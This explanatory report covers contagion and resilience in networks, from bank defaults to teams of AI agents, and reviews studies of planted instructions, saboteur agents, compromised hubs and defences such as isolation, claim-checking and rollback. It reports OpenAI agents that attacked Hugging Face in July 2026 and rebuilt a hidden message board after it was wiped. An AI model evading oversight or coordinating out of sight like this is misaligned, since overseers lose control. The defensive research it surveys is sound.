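Using more products gives an attacker more places to look for a weakness. Suppose each product has a 10% chance of being open to attack when an attacker tries it, independently of the others. Company A uses one product for everything, while companies B and C each divide their work equally among three. B keeps its products separate. C's products store each other's passwords, so an attacker who enters one can take over the other two.

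| | One product | Three separate products | Three products that open the way to each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any compromise | 10% | 27% | 27% |
| Chance that everything is compromised | 10% | 0.1% | 27% |
| Average share compromised | 10% | 10% | 27% |

With three separate products, the chance of losing everything falls from one in ten to one in a thousand. Some damage becomes almost three times as likely, though, and the average loss stays the same. A hospital might gladly accept this trade-off, because it can cope with a partial failure much better than a complete one. However, if compromising one product gives an attacker access to the others, three products are worse than one on all three measures.

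Diversity does more to keep a service running than to keep its data private. A company that keeps the same customer records in three different systems is less likely to lose access to them, but an attacker who enters any one system can copy all the records.

The 10% chance of an open weakness will also probably rise as a company adds products, because a security team that has to learn three systems has less time to look after each. If the chance rose to 15% per product, the average loss would rise to 15% too, even if the products were completely separate. The company would then be less likely to lose everything at once but would lose more on average.

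Bruce Schneier, one of the seven experts behind the 2003 report, told Scripps News that phones and computers are relatively secure because Apple, Google and Microsoft employ dedicated engineers to design them well and repair new flaws. Cheap household devices generally lack that support, and often the only way to fix a flaw is to replace the device. This favours a few well-maintained products over many neglected ones, which is consistent with the report's argument against relying on Microsoft alone. An old camera that nobody updates adds variety to an office network, but if it can connect to the office computers, it may also give an attacker a way to reach them.

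## When is a centralised or tightly linked network the safer one?

Schneier's argument for a few well-maintained products is partly an argument for central control. A company that runs one system for everyone has the resources to monitor it closely and can repair it or shut it down for everyone at once.

### One place to watch, repair and shut off

A central defender can see patterns that separate owners miss. Suppose an attacker tries one password on each of 10,000 accounts. If each account is on its owner's computer, each owner sees a single failed login, which looks like a typing mistake. A provider that hosts all the accounts sees 10,000 failed logins in a row and can block the attacker.

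Monitoring also takes staff. A firm with one security specialist has someone on duty for about a quarter of the week's 168 hours. Covering every hour takes at least five specialists, and a provider can pay for them by spreading the cost over thousands of customers.

Central repair is faster too. Suppose a compromise is spreading among 10,000 assistants with a reproduction number R of 2.1, and a patch makes an assistant immune. A provider that runs all the assistants might patch them in a day. If each assistant's owner has to install the patch instead, and a tenth of the remaining owners do so each day, 48% of the assistants are still vulnerable after a week. Each compromised assistant then compromises about one other, so the outbreak is only just starting to shrink. After 30 days, more than 400 assistants are still unpatched.

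OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update and the cancelling of Drift's tokens were central repairs of this kind, but after the LiteLLM attack each affected organisation had to replace its own keys.

A harmful system without a centre is much harder to stop. The music-sharing service Napster kept a central index of its users' files and shut down in 2001 after losing in court. Gnutella, which let users' computers search each other directly, had no central index for a court to close. Similarly, the developer of a freely downloadable AI model cannot recall the copies, and no provider could cut off a worm that ran its own model on hijacked household devices.

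All of this assumes the defenders control the centre and notice the problem. CrowdStrike's faulty update travelled through the same channel that normally delivers protection, and an attacker who takes over an emergency off switch can use it to cause an outage. But removing the centre does not guarantee safety. In the simulated naming games, some populations with few links were easier to tip than fully linked ones.

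### Six banks and two losses

Links between members can also protect a network by sharing a loss so widely that nobody fails. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) show in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* that when banks lend to one another, the same links can absorb a small loss and spread a large one.

In a small version of the model, six banks each earn £22 million and owe £20 million to depositors and staff, whom they must pay first. That leaves each bank £2 million to spare. Each bank also owes £50 million to other banks and has £50 million to collect from them. A bank defaults if it can't pay everything it owes.

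Suppose six banks each owe £10 million to each of the others, and one of them loses £7 million. That bank earns £15 million and collects £50 million from the other five. After paying its depositors and staff, it has £45 million left for the other banks, £5 million less than it owes them. Each of the five receives £1 million less than it expected and covers the gap from its spare £2 million, so only the bank that took the loss defaults.

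In a ring, each bank owes all £50 million to the next one, so a single neighbour bears the whole £5 million shortfall. The neighbour uses up its spare £2 million and pays the third bank £3 million too little. The third bank passes on a shortfall of £1 million, which the fourth can absorb, so three banks default in total.

Now suppose the loss is £15 million and every bank again owes every other. Even if the stricken bank collects all £50 million it is owed, it falls £13 million short, or £2.6 million for each of the others. That is more than they have to spare, so they pay less too, including to the stricken bank, which can then pay even less. All six banks end up defaulting, with the stricken bank paying the other banks nothing and each of them paying only £10 million of the £50 million it owes.

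Splitting the banks into two groups of three, with no debts between the groups, gives a different pattern.

| Loss at one bank | Defaults if every bank owes every other | Defaults in a ring | Defaults in two separate groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| £7 million | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| £15 million | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The switch comes when the loss exceeds all the spare money in the network. With n banks that each earn a and owe v to outsiders, the threshold is

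**ε\* = n(a − v)**

which is 6 × £2 million, or £12 million, in the example. Below it, the fully linked network is the safest of all and the ring is the most fragile, provided the debts between banks are large enough. Above it, the fully linked network is as bad as the ring, and a network of weakly connected groups does better.

Acemoglu and colleagues explain this by two shock absorbers. Healthy banks have spare money, which dense links put to full use, and outside creditors bear part of a large loss. The depositors and staff of the bank hit by the £15 million loss bear only £3 million of it in the fully linked network, but £9 million in the separate groups, so they pay for the protection of the three banks in the other group.

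Several losses at once have the same effect as one large loss. If two of the six banks each lose £7 million, the £14 million total exceeds the threshold, and a fully linked network collapses even though it could have absorbed either loss alone. Banks that all rely on the same faulty model could suffer such losses together.

*Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2014) finds that giving each organisation more partners at first lets failures spread further, but eventually limits their spread. Suppose that each failure costs an organisation's partners £12 million in total, shared equally, and that any organisation losing more than £2 million also fails. If each organisation has one partner, a failure takes down that partner and stops there. If each has three, every partner of a failed organisation loses £4 million and fails too, so failures can spread through the whole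 network if all the organisations are connected. If each has ten, each partner loses only £1.2 million and survives.

Elliott and colleagues distinguish the number of partners an organisation has from how much it depends on them. Greater dependence makes a first failure less likely, because the organisation's value depends less on its own fortunes, but it exposes more partners when a failure happens. Networks are most dangerous when both measures are intermediate.

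### Money is divided, but instructions are copied

The bank model applies best to loss of service. When a server fails, the others divide its traffic, much as creditors divide a bank's shortfall. Microsoft's gateway collapsed when that traffic exceeded what the remaining servers could handle.

The model also applies to some numerical errors. If an agent averages ten colleagues' sales forecasts and one of them is 20% too high, the average is 2% too high. With more colleagues, the error shrinks further.

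Unlike a financial loss, a planted instruction or stolen data doesn't shrink when it is spread across more recipients. A bank that is £5 million short passes £1 million of the shortfall to each of five creditors, but an agent that forwards an instruction to five colleagues gives each of them the whole instruction and still has it afterwards. There is no fixed loss for the network to absorb, and adding a sixth recipient doesn't weaken the other five copies. More links help only if they make a recipient less likely to act on the instruction, for example because it compares messages from several senders or pays less attention to each.

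Which member is the most dangerous also depends on how failure spreads. In the spread model behind the condition βλ > δ, the leading eigenvector shows where an error contributes most to early growth. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that this kind of measure can misidentify the most dangerous bank, because defaults start only when losses pass a limit. They use a measure of distance between two banks that accounts for all the chains of debt linking them and the size of those debts. The same caution applies to servers that work normally until they overload. A regulator ranking AI providers by importance would therefore need to know whether the main worry is an outage or a planted instruction.

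Separate groups have the same advantage in AI networks, because an instruction that cannot leave a group cannot compromise systems outside it. But a group that is cut off also loses the others' help, such as spare capacity or a second opinion.

### Who should decide when something goes wrong

Central defence needs somebody at the centre who understands what is happening. Perrow doubted this was possible in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so operators have to follow set procedures immediately, which requires central control. Complexity produces failures that no procedure foresaw, so the people closest to the trouble need freedom to investigate and improvise. An organisation can't easily demand both instant obedience and independent judgement from the same operators. Perrow concluded that society should abandon a few technologies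 of this kind, including nuclear power.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. In the 1980s they began to study "high-reliability organisations", which ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. On US Navy aircraft carriers, they found that rank governed routine work, but when the pace rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing that looked unsafe. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick later argued that a shared culture makes this possible, because people who have absorbed the same assumptions can decide separately and still act together.

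The carriers show that an organisation can combine central rules with local discretion, but they are not a full answer to Perrow. A pilot who misses the deck can usually go round and try again, so the system has more slack than it first appears to have. The Navy also pays for constant practice and for several people to watch the same operation.

For AI agents, the closest equivalent would be a central set of rules combined with permission for any agent or person to stop a doubtful action. A culture of shared assumptions works as a safeguard when people still notice different things. Copies of one model already share assumptions, but they also share mistakes, and an agent can stop an unsafe action only if it recognises the danger.

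### What looseness costs

Weick had earlier made the best-known defence of loose coupling in his 1976 article *Educational Organizations as Loosely Coupled Systems*. He described schools in which teachers, heads and inspectors respond to one another but remain largely separate, so a change in one classroom may have little effect on the next. He thought this had advantages, though most came with a drawback.

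In a loosely coupled school, a failing department need not harm the others, but it also gets less help. Teachers can adapt to their own pupils and try new methods, but a good method may never reach the classroom next door. The school can ignore passing fashions, and for the same reason it may keep practices that stopped working years ago. It spends less on coordination, but its managers have little power to correct problems.

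Weick also thought that many independent parts sense their surroundings better than one solid block, as loose sand registers the wind better than a rock. The danger is that the parts react to every small change around them.

Suppose 50 clinics each run their own AI assistant, with no links between them. An instruction planted in one clinic's assistant stays there, and 50 assistants working with different patients may discover a new kind of attack sooner than one central system would. But if one clinic finds the attack on Monday, the other 49 may still be vulnerable on Friday, because no channel carries the warning or the repair. A channel for warnings would help, but it would also link the clinics, and an attacker could use it to send false warnings.

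### Why experiments with agent teams disagree

The strongest argument for a hub within a team of agents is that it can compare the others' work. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) sets this out mathematically. Suppose ten workers each complete one part of a report, each part has a 2% chance of containing an error, and a program joins the parts together without checking them. The chance of at least one error is then about 18%, nine times the chance for a single worker. A hub that sees every part and the original task before combining the parts can notice inconsistencies. If it catches three-quarters of the errors, the chance that one gets through falls to about 5%.

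Measurements support the general idea. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents and four kinds of team in 260 combinations of structure, model and task. Teams whose members worked separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator that checked the work. These factors describe errors in the record of the agents' work. They can't in general be ratios of wrong final answers, because if a single agent already fails a third of its tasks, no team can fail 17 times as often. The errors were also ordinary mistakes, with no attacker trying to mislead the coordinator.

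The same study found that no structure was best for every task. Central coordination improved performance by 80.8% on financial analysis that agents could divide into parts. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent.

Studies that deliberately introduce a bad agent seem to contradict each other. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found that hierarchies withstood a bad agent best. They tested six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Performance on coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in "flat" teams whose members all talk to each other, and 23.7% in chains. The 5.5% figure is doubtful, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1%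 and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors. The ranking was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors.

In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) took a less favourable view of central control. They gave teams of five GPT-4o agents harmful medical requests and replaced one randomly chosen agent with a saboteur that invented citations, evidence and professional agreement. Another AI model scored the first 100 tokens of the output from 0 to 90 for compliance with medical ethics.

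| Design | How the agents work | Score without saboteur | Score with saboteur | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | They exchange messages directly | 81.8 | 79.7 | 2.6% |
| Layers | Each layer passes its work on, and the last one summarises | 78.3 | 75.8 | 3.2% |
| Centralised | A leader gives the verdict | 76.2 | 71.6 | 6.0% |
| Shared pool | They all use one common store of information | 75.8 | 69.2 | 8.7% |

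After three rounds of discussion, the fall had grown to 17.2% in the centralised team but stayed at 2 to 3% in the decentralised team. Increasing the centralised team from three agents to six reduced the damage only from 7.2% to 5.9%.

Part of the disagreement comes from where the fault enters. In their main tests, Huang and colleagues put it in a worker, such as a debater or a problem-solver, and never in the judge or critic who had the last word. When they moved it to an agent that gives out tasks, in one flat team and one chain, the damage was greater. The flat team scored 29.3 on coding problems with a faulty assistant, but 25.3 when the agent instructing the assistant was faulty. This agrees with what Xie and colleagues found when they planted errors at hubs and workers. In *MedSentry*, the saboteur was a member chosen at random. If the leader could be chosen, the saboteur gave the verdict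 in about one centralised run in five.

The studies also measure different things. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a judge has some chance of recognising a correct solution. Whether medical advice is ethical is less clear-cut, and an invented citation may persuade a leader that can't look it up. Chen and colleagues also graded only the leader's verdict in the centralised design but the whole exchange in the decentralised one. Four honest agents can improve the grade of an exchange even if a user would have followed the fifth agent's advice. This difference in grading can't fully explain the results, though, because they also graded the shared pool as a whole and it did worst.

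Who checks whom may best explain why some networks are safer than others. In one of the hierarchies that Huang and colleagues tested, two agents argued for their own answers and a judge chose between them, so the judge had an alternative to the faulty answer. In a chain, the tester received only what the coder had written, with no other version to compare it against. One of the two "flat" systems had only two agents, so it was a poor test of a well-connected mesh. The hierarchy's advantage may therefore come as much from having several answers as from having an agent in charge. In the shared pool of *MedSentry*, every agent could read the saboteur's claims, and no agent was assigned to check them before they spread.

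Both studies improved their weaker designs by adding a central checker. In a chain of coding agents, a faulty coder reduced the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and an inspector that read and corrected every message raised it to 74.4. In *MedSentry*, a supervising agent that could identify and isolate the saboteur raised the shared pool's score from 69.1 to 76.0, close to its score without an attack. Each checker was a new hub, and neither study tested a compromised checker.

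Whether a hub makes a team safer depends largely on that possibility. Suppose four workers report to a hub that catches three-quarters of their errors, and an accidental fault is equally likely to strike any of the five agents. The fault gets through 40% of the time: 20% because it strikes the hub, and 20% because it strikes a worker and the hub misses it. Without the hub's checks, it would always get through.

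An attacker can choose whether to target a worker or the hub. Suppose an attempt to compromise a worker succeeds 20% of the time, and the hub's checks leave the attack only a 5% chance of getting through. If the hub is as easy to compromise as a worker, the attacker can attack it directly, succeed 20% of the time and control what every worker receives. The hub therefore has to be much harder to take over than the workers it checks, which is unlikely if it runs the same model and reads the same untrusted messages.

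## How can one compromise be kept from spreading?

An early compromise grows only if βλ > δ, so a defender can give the network fewer or narrower links (a lower λ), make each link less likely to pass the compromise on (a lower β), or clean agents faster (a higher δ). In the star of 101 agents, where R was 2.5, a defender using only one of these measures would have to cut λ from 10 to below 4, cut β from 0.05 to below 0.02, or raise δ from 0.2 to above 0.5. Smaller changes can be enough when combined. Cutting λ and β by a quarter each and raising δ by half brings R down to 0.94, so the compromise dies out.

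### Separating agents, memories and permissions

Splitting the star's 100 workers among seven hubs, with 14 or 15 workers per hub and no contact between the groups, lowers λ to 3.9 and R to just below 1. If the seven hubs all write to each other, λ rises to 7.8 and R to about 2, which undoes much of the gain.

Another option is to keep a link but restrict what it can carry. If workers can send their hub only numbers and dates, a planted instruction can travel from the hub to the workers but not back, so it can't keep spreading. False numbers can still get through, though, and workers can't report anything that doesn't fit the format.

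Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) review research on this kind of separation in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*. They list five boundaries to protect. Four separate an agent from its user, its tools, the actions it carries out and other agents, and the fifth separates the whole system from its surroundings. They argue that boundaries work better when the system's structure enforces them than when they exist only as instructions to the model. For example, a planted instruction may mislead an assistant into sending Alice's calendar to strangers even if it was told never to, but the assistant can't send the calendar if its software has no permission to do so.

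For links between agents, Jing and colleagues suggest that dividing memory and permissions may last longer as a defence than filtering prompts. If ten assistants share one store of notes, a malicious instruction saved by one can reach the other nine. If each project has its own store, the instruction reaches only the assistants on that project, but the same is true of useful notes. The review has no experiments of its own, so it doesn't show how much this reduces spread.

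Under the principle of least privilege, each agent has only the permissions its current task requires. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes software that enforces this when agents delegate parts of their tasks down a chain. Each agent can pass on only permissions it has itself, and the permissions it passes on expire. An agent allowed to spend £500 therefore cannot create a helper allowed to spend £1,000. Least privilege limits the damage each compromised agent can do, but it does less to stop the compromise from spreading, because an agent can repeat a false claim without exceeding its permissions.

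Separation also fails if it misses a link. According to Zhan and colleagues, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had legitimate credentials for a shared software repository and used it to leave messages for each other. Blocking direct messages achieves little if agents can still write to a place that others read.

### Protecting hubs first

In the star, making the hub immune is enough to stop growth. If a defender protected only workers, 85 of the 100 would have to be immune before R fell below 1. In the full mesh, 97 of the 101 agents would need protection.

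No real protection is perfect, but the calculation shows that a limited budget should go to protecting the hub. The hub could run a different model from its workers, read untrusted material only after another program has reduced it to a fixed format, and require a person's approval before sending an instruction to every worker. These measures would slow down the hub and everything that waits for it.

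The defender also has to know which agents are hubs. The experiment with shared files showed that an agent's number of readers is a better guide to this than its job title.

### Cutting links after an alarm

G-Safeguard, an earlier defence, monitors the pattern of messages between agents and cuts the outgoing links of any agent it flags. Zhan and colleagues compared this kind of cut with other responses in 54 runs of small agent teams. Every method received the same alarm, which correctly identified the faulty output, so the comparison did not test G-Safeguard's ability to detect an attack.

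| Response to the alarm | Runs with no faulty action afterwards | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the flagged agent's future links | 12 of 54 | 100% |
| Stop the flagged agent's team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| Block every action of the protected kinds | 54 of 54 | 65% |
| Stop all work further down the line | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Airlock: pause every affected agent | 54 of 54 | 83% |
| Airlock: block selected actions | 54 of 54 | 100% |

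Cutting the flagged agent's links usually came too late because other agents had already read its output. In a simulated smart-home service, 15 of 81 tasks depended on a faulty schedule by the time a late alarm came, and the service had carried out seven wrong lamp commands. Without intervention, 13 more wrong commands followed, and cutting the source's links prevented only two of them.

Airlock keeps a record of what each agent has read. After an alarm, it follows the record forward from the faulty output to find every affected agent. It can then pause all of these agents or block only the actions that matter. In most tests, the difference in how much healthy work the two options preserved was not statistically significant. When compromised agents kept starting new tasks, pausing every affected agent preserved 54% of healthy work, while selective blocking preserved all of it.

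The selective method leaves compromised agents running, which is safe only if the operator has chosen the right actions to protect. In the smart-home service, it stopped every wrong lamp command after the late alarm, but the assistant still gave users about 33 answers based on the faulty schedule because the researchers had not marked answers for protection.

The record slows handovers between agents. Each took 165 to 836 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 50 in a common agent framework, although whole tasks took about as long as before. The record is also a central component that can become overloaded. With 63 sites, it fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only one run in 22 stayed free of faulty actions after the alarm.

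The largest uncertainty is whether a compromise will be detected. Airlock's built-in detectors look for agents that exceed their permissions or time limits, and they caught 35 of 36 such faults. An agent can make a plausible false claim without exceeding either, so something else has to detect it.

### Checking claims before they travel

Xie and colleagues built a layer that screens messages claim by claim. If an agent writes, "The sales data has moved to a new server, and the report is due on Friday," the layer splits this into two claims and compares each with a record of those it has already confirmed. It passes on a claim that the record supports. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer returns the message to the sender with the evidence for a rewrite. After several failed attempts, it removes the claim and sends the rest.

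Claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts are difficult to handle. The fastest mode marks them as unverified, forwards them, and keeps them out of the confirmed record. The strictest mode uses another AI model to help check all of them against a knowledge base, while the middle mode checks only those from hubs, such as agents that summarise others' work or make decisions. The record also stores where each claim came from, so an investigator can trace an error to its source.

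The researchers tested the layer on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, and compared it with agents that reviewed their own messages before sending them.

| Method | Final product free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per successful run | Time per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 seconds |
| Fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 seconds |
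| Check hubs' uncertain claims | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 seconds |
| Check all uncertain claims | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 seconds |

Checking only the hubs gave almost the same protection as checking every agent, and used little more than half as many tokens. This is the most direct evidence for protecting hubs first, though it comes from teams of only a few agents.

The percentages are averages over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. The fastest mode averaged 89%, but only 58.3% on LangGraph against false claims presented as company policy. Even the strictest mode reached only 76.7% on LangGraph against false claims presented as urgent security fixes.

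Detection alone made almost no difference. When the researchers kept the checks but removed blocking and rewriting, the final product was free of the error in 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% without any defence. The detection-only runs still used almost 35,000 tokens each, nearly five times as many as unprotected runs.

The layer can check claims only against its knowledge base, which the researchers built themselves. A team working on something new would produce many claims that no such source could settle. The researchers also did not test attackers who adapt to the layer's decisions or have deeper access to the system. And since every message passes through the layer, it is a new hub to protect.

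### Memories of attacks that never happened

Changing the agents themselves can also lower β. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) gave agents a false memory of receiving a malicious message and handling it safely, which they call a vaccine. In the passive version, the agent remembers only refusing, while in the active version it also remembers warning the others. The researchers compared both vaccines with general safety instructions that told agents either just to be wary or also to act against the spread.

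The test simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker sent one of them a message designed to make the team carry out a dangerous reaction. The researchers ran 36 simulations for each combination of defence and model, using five OpenAI models from 2024. In a separate test, they measured how often agents followed unusual but harmless requests.

| Defence | Runs without the dangerous reaction | Harmless requests followed |
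|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instructions to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instructions to resist actively | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

All four defences reduced the number of successful attacks, but only the instructions made agents noticeably less cooperative. One version of GPT-4o followed 91.7% of harmless requests without a defence but only 16.7% when told to resist actively. The short warning in *Mind Viruses* that made agents almost immune to planted beliefs was also an instruction, so its effect on ordinary requests should be tested too.

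The active vaccine prevented the reaction more often than the instructions did, but the difference is within the margin of error, so its main advantage is that it preserved cooperation. It didn't help GPT-3.5, which avoided the reaction slightly less often with the vaccine than with no defence, though chance could explain the difference. Peigné and colleagues point out that following an odd request is only a rough measure of cooperation, and that they used simple attacks. An attacker who knew about the vaccine might find a message that didn't resemble the remembered one.

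### A cure that spreads like the attack

The defence in *Cowpox* is for large populations in which the defender controls only a few agents. Wu and colleagues tested it against the harmful image from *Agent Smith*, an image that agents kept choosing from their albums to show to others.

A defended agent checks its own conversations for harmful output. When it finds some, it alters either the image responsible or a harmless one so that other agents will retrieve the new version instead of the attack. This new image, the cure, produces ordinary conversation, and agents pass it on for the same reason they passed on the attack. This raises δ and lowers β, because an agent that already has the cure is harder to compromise. In the researchers' model, the attack eventually disappears if the cure converts compromised agents faster than the attack converts cured ones back.

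With four defended agents among 128, at most about 3% of the population was misbehaving after 50 rounds, compared with 94 to 99% without the cure. But the cure could start only after the attack had reached a defended agent, and by round 32, between 84 and 92% of agents had misbehaved at least once. If each agent had controlled a payment account, most of the harm would have been done before the population recovered. With 16 defended agents, the peak share of misbehaving agents fell to about 40%.

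When an attacker used the cure to build a new attack, a second, much smaller wave followed. The cure also could not restore all the information that agents had lost, and it made their conversations more repetitive. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) argues that cures of this kind introduce a bias of their own by changing which items agents prefer to retrieve, and don't remove the source of the attack.

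The method depends on agents choosing what to pass on by a score the defender can calculate. Wu and colleagues tested it only in the picture-chat simulation, so it may not work for agents that exchange reports or code.

### Rollback and what it leaves behind

Another way to clean a system is to return it to a saved state from before the compromise. In the *Airlock* experiments, LangGraph's built-in rollback prevented faulty actions after the alarm in all 18 runs that tested it with faulty content. But it kept only 16% of healthy work and had to repeat the rest, including 25 actions outside the system. Some outside actions, such as paying an invoice, do harm when repeated.

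Rollback can't undo data theft, and restoring a state saved after the attack but before the alarm brings the compromise back.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, review 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and distinguish containment, which stops further spread, from recovery. Recovery also requires finding every copy, withdrawing permissions that compromised agents have passed on, repairing stored information and confirming that the system is safe again. They find that researchers have tested recovery less directly than prevention or containment.

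Cleaning a compromised system may not help for long if the cause remains. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository that its agents were using as a message board. Zhan and colleagues report that newly started agents built another board within two days, apparently without needing the old one's contents, and the attack followed.

### Ten votes from one model

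Important decisions can require several agents to agree, so that one compromised agent cannot decide alone. In 1980, the computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, which may lie and tell different members different things. A group of ten can therefore tolerate three. The problem is usually called Byzantine agreement, after their later comparison of the members to generals of a Byzantine army, some of whom may be traitors.

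A common voting scheme shows why ten members are enough to tolerate three faulty ones. The three faulty members may never answer, so seven votes have to be enough for a decision. Any two sets of seven members out of ten have at least four members in common. At most three of those are faulty, so at least one is honest and won't vote for two conflicting decisions, which means the two decisions can't both get seven votes. With nine members, six votes would have to be enough, and two sets of six might have only the three faulty members in common, who could vote for both decisions.

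The protection takes time and messages. If every member writes to every other member, one round requires 90 messages for ten members and 9,900 for a hundred.

The guarantee holds only while no more than three of the ten members are faulty, and the proof doesn't show that this is likely. Suppose a certain kind of input misleads each agent 10% of the time. If the agents err independently, it misleads more than three of them only about 1.3% of the time. If all ten run one model and always fail together, they vote unanimously for the wrong decision 10% of the time, so the group is no safer than a single agent.

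To survive the failure of any one model, a group of ten needs at least four models, with no more than three members running on each. Even then, one input that misleads two models could affect six members, and models from different developers share many mistakes. The voting procedure ensures only that honest members reach the same decision, and that decision can still be wrong if they all rely on the same false report.

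The group must also control who belongs to it. Yang and colleagues point out that a limit on the share of faulty members means little if agents can join freely or create new agents. If three of ten members are faulty and one of them adds a copy of itself, four of eleven are now faulty, but a group of eleven can still tolerate only three.

### Updates, halts and fallbacks

Customers can ask a shared supplier how it releases updates, even though they usually can't change its network. A supplier with 10,000 customers might send an update to 100 of them, to another 1,000 an hour later, and to the rest an hour after that. A fault that crashes computers immediately would affect only the first 100 customers if the supplier stopped the release within the hour. After its 2024 outage, CrowdStrike said it would introduce staged releases for the type of update that had caused the outage.

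An automatic halt stops the release when a chosen measure, such as the number of crashes, becomes much worse among updated customers than among the rest. It can act within minutes, while CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its update. But it responds only to what software can measure quickly. It would probably have missed Microsoft's gateway defect, which caused no trouble for over three months, and the flattery in GPT-4o, which early users liked. An attacker can also design an altered update to behave normally until every customer has it.

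Staging also delays repairs. In the example, 8,900 customers would wait two hours for a fix that might be urgent. Customers who choose to delay updates face the same trade-off. Anyone who waited a day before installing new versions of LiteLLM would have avoided both altered versions, which the index blocked within hours, but would also have received every security fix a day late.

A fallback from another provider protects against loss of service. Suppose a main provider and its fallback are each unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for less than an hour a year. If a fifth of the main provider's downtime comes from a network or cloud service that the fallback also uses, both are down together for about 18 hours a year.

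These figures assume that the switch works. A different model may misread instructions written for the first one or return answers in a format that other software can't process. A useful test is therefore to move real work to the fallback for an hour or so, check the results, and confirm that the fallback has enough capacity and its own valid access keys. Keeping the fallback ready costs money and may mean storing the same data in a second place.

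The incidents show what can happen without staged releases, halts or independent fallbacks, but not how often these measures would stop a compromise, particularly one that changes a model's behaviour without interrupting its service.

### Rules for critical suppliers

Financial regulators in the EU and the UK can now supervise some technology suppliers directly, as well as the banks that use them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, report major incidents, test their systems and plan how they would leave a supplier that supports a critical function.

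European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical, inspect it and recommend changes. They can fine it for refusing to provide information or allow an inspection. Their recommendations aren't binding, but as a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to stop using the supplier's service. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

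Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the UK Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. The regulators' rules for these suppliers took effect in January 2025 and cover incident reporting, testing and how suppliers manage their own dependencies. The rules apply only once the Treasury has designated a supplier, and it had not designated any when the Treasury Committee reported a year later.

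It will be hard to tell whether either set of rules works, because very large outages are rare and regulators have no comparable group of firms outside the rules. The rules are also better suited to outages than to a service that keeps running but gives bad advice. If a shared model misjudged the same kind of loan at fifty banks, each bank might see only a few bad decisions and not recognise an incident to report.
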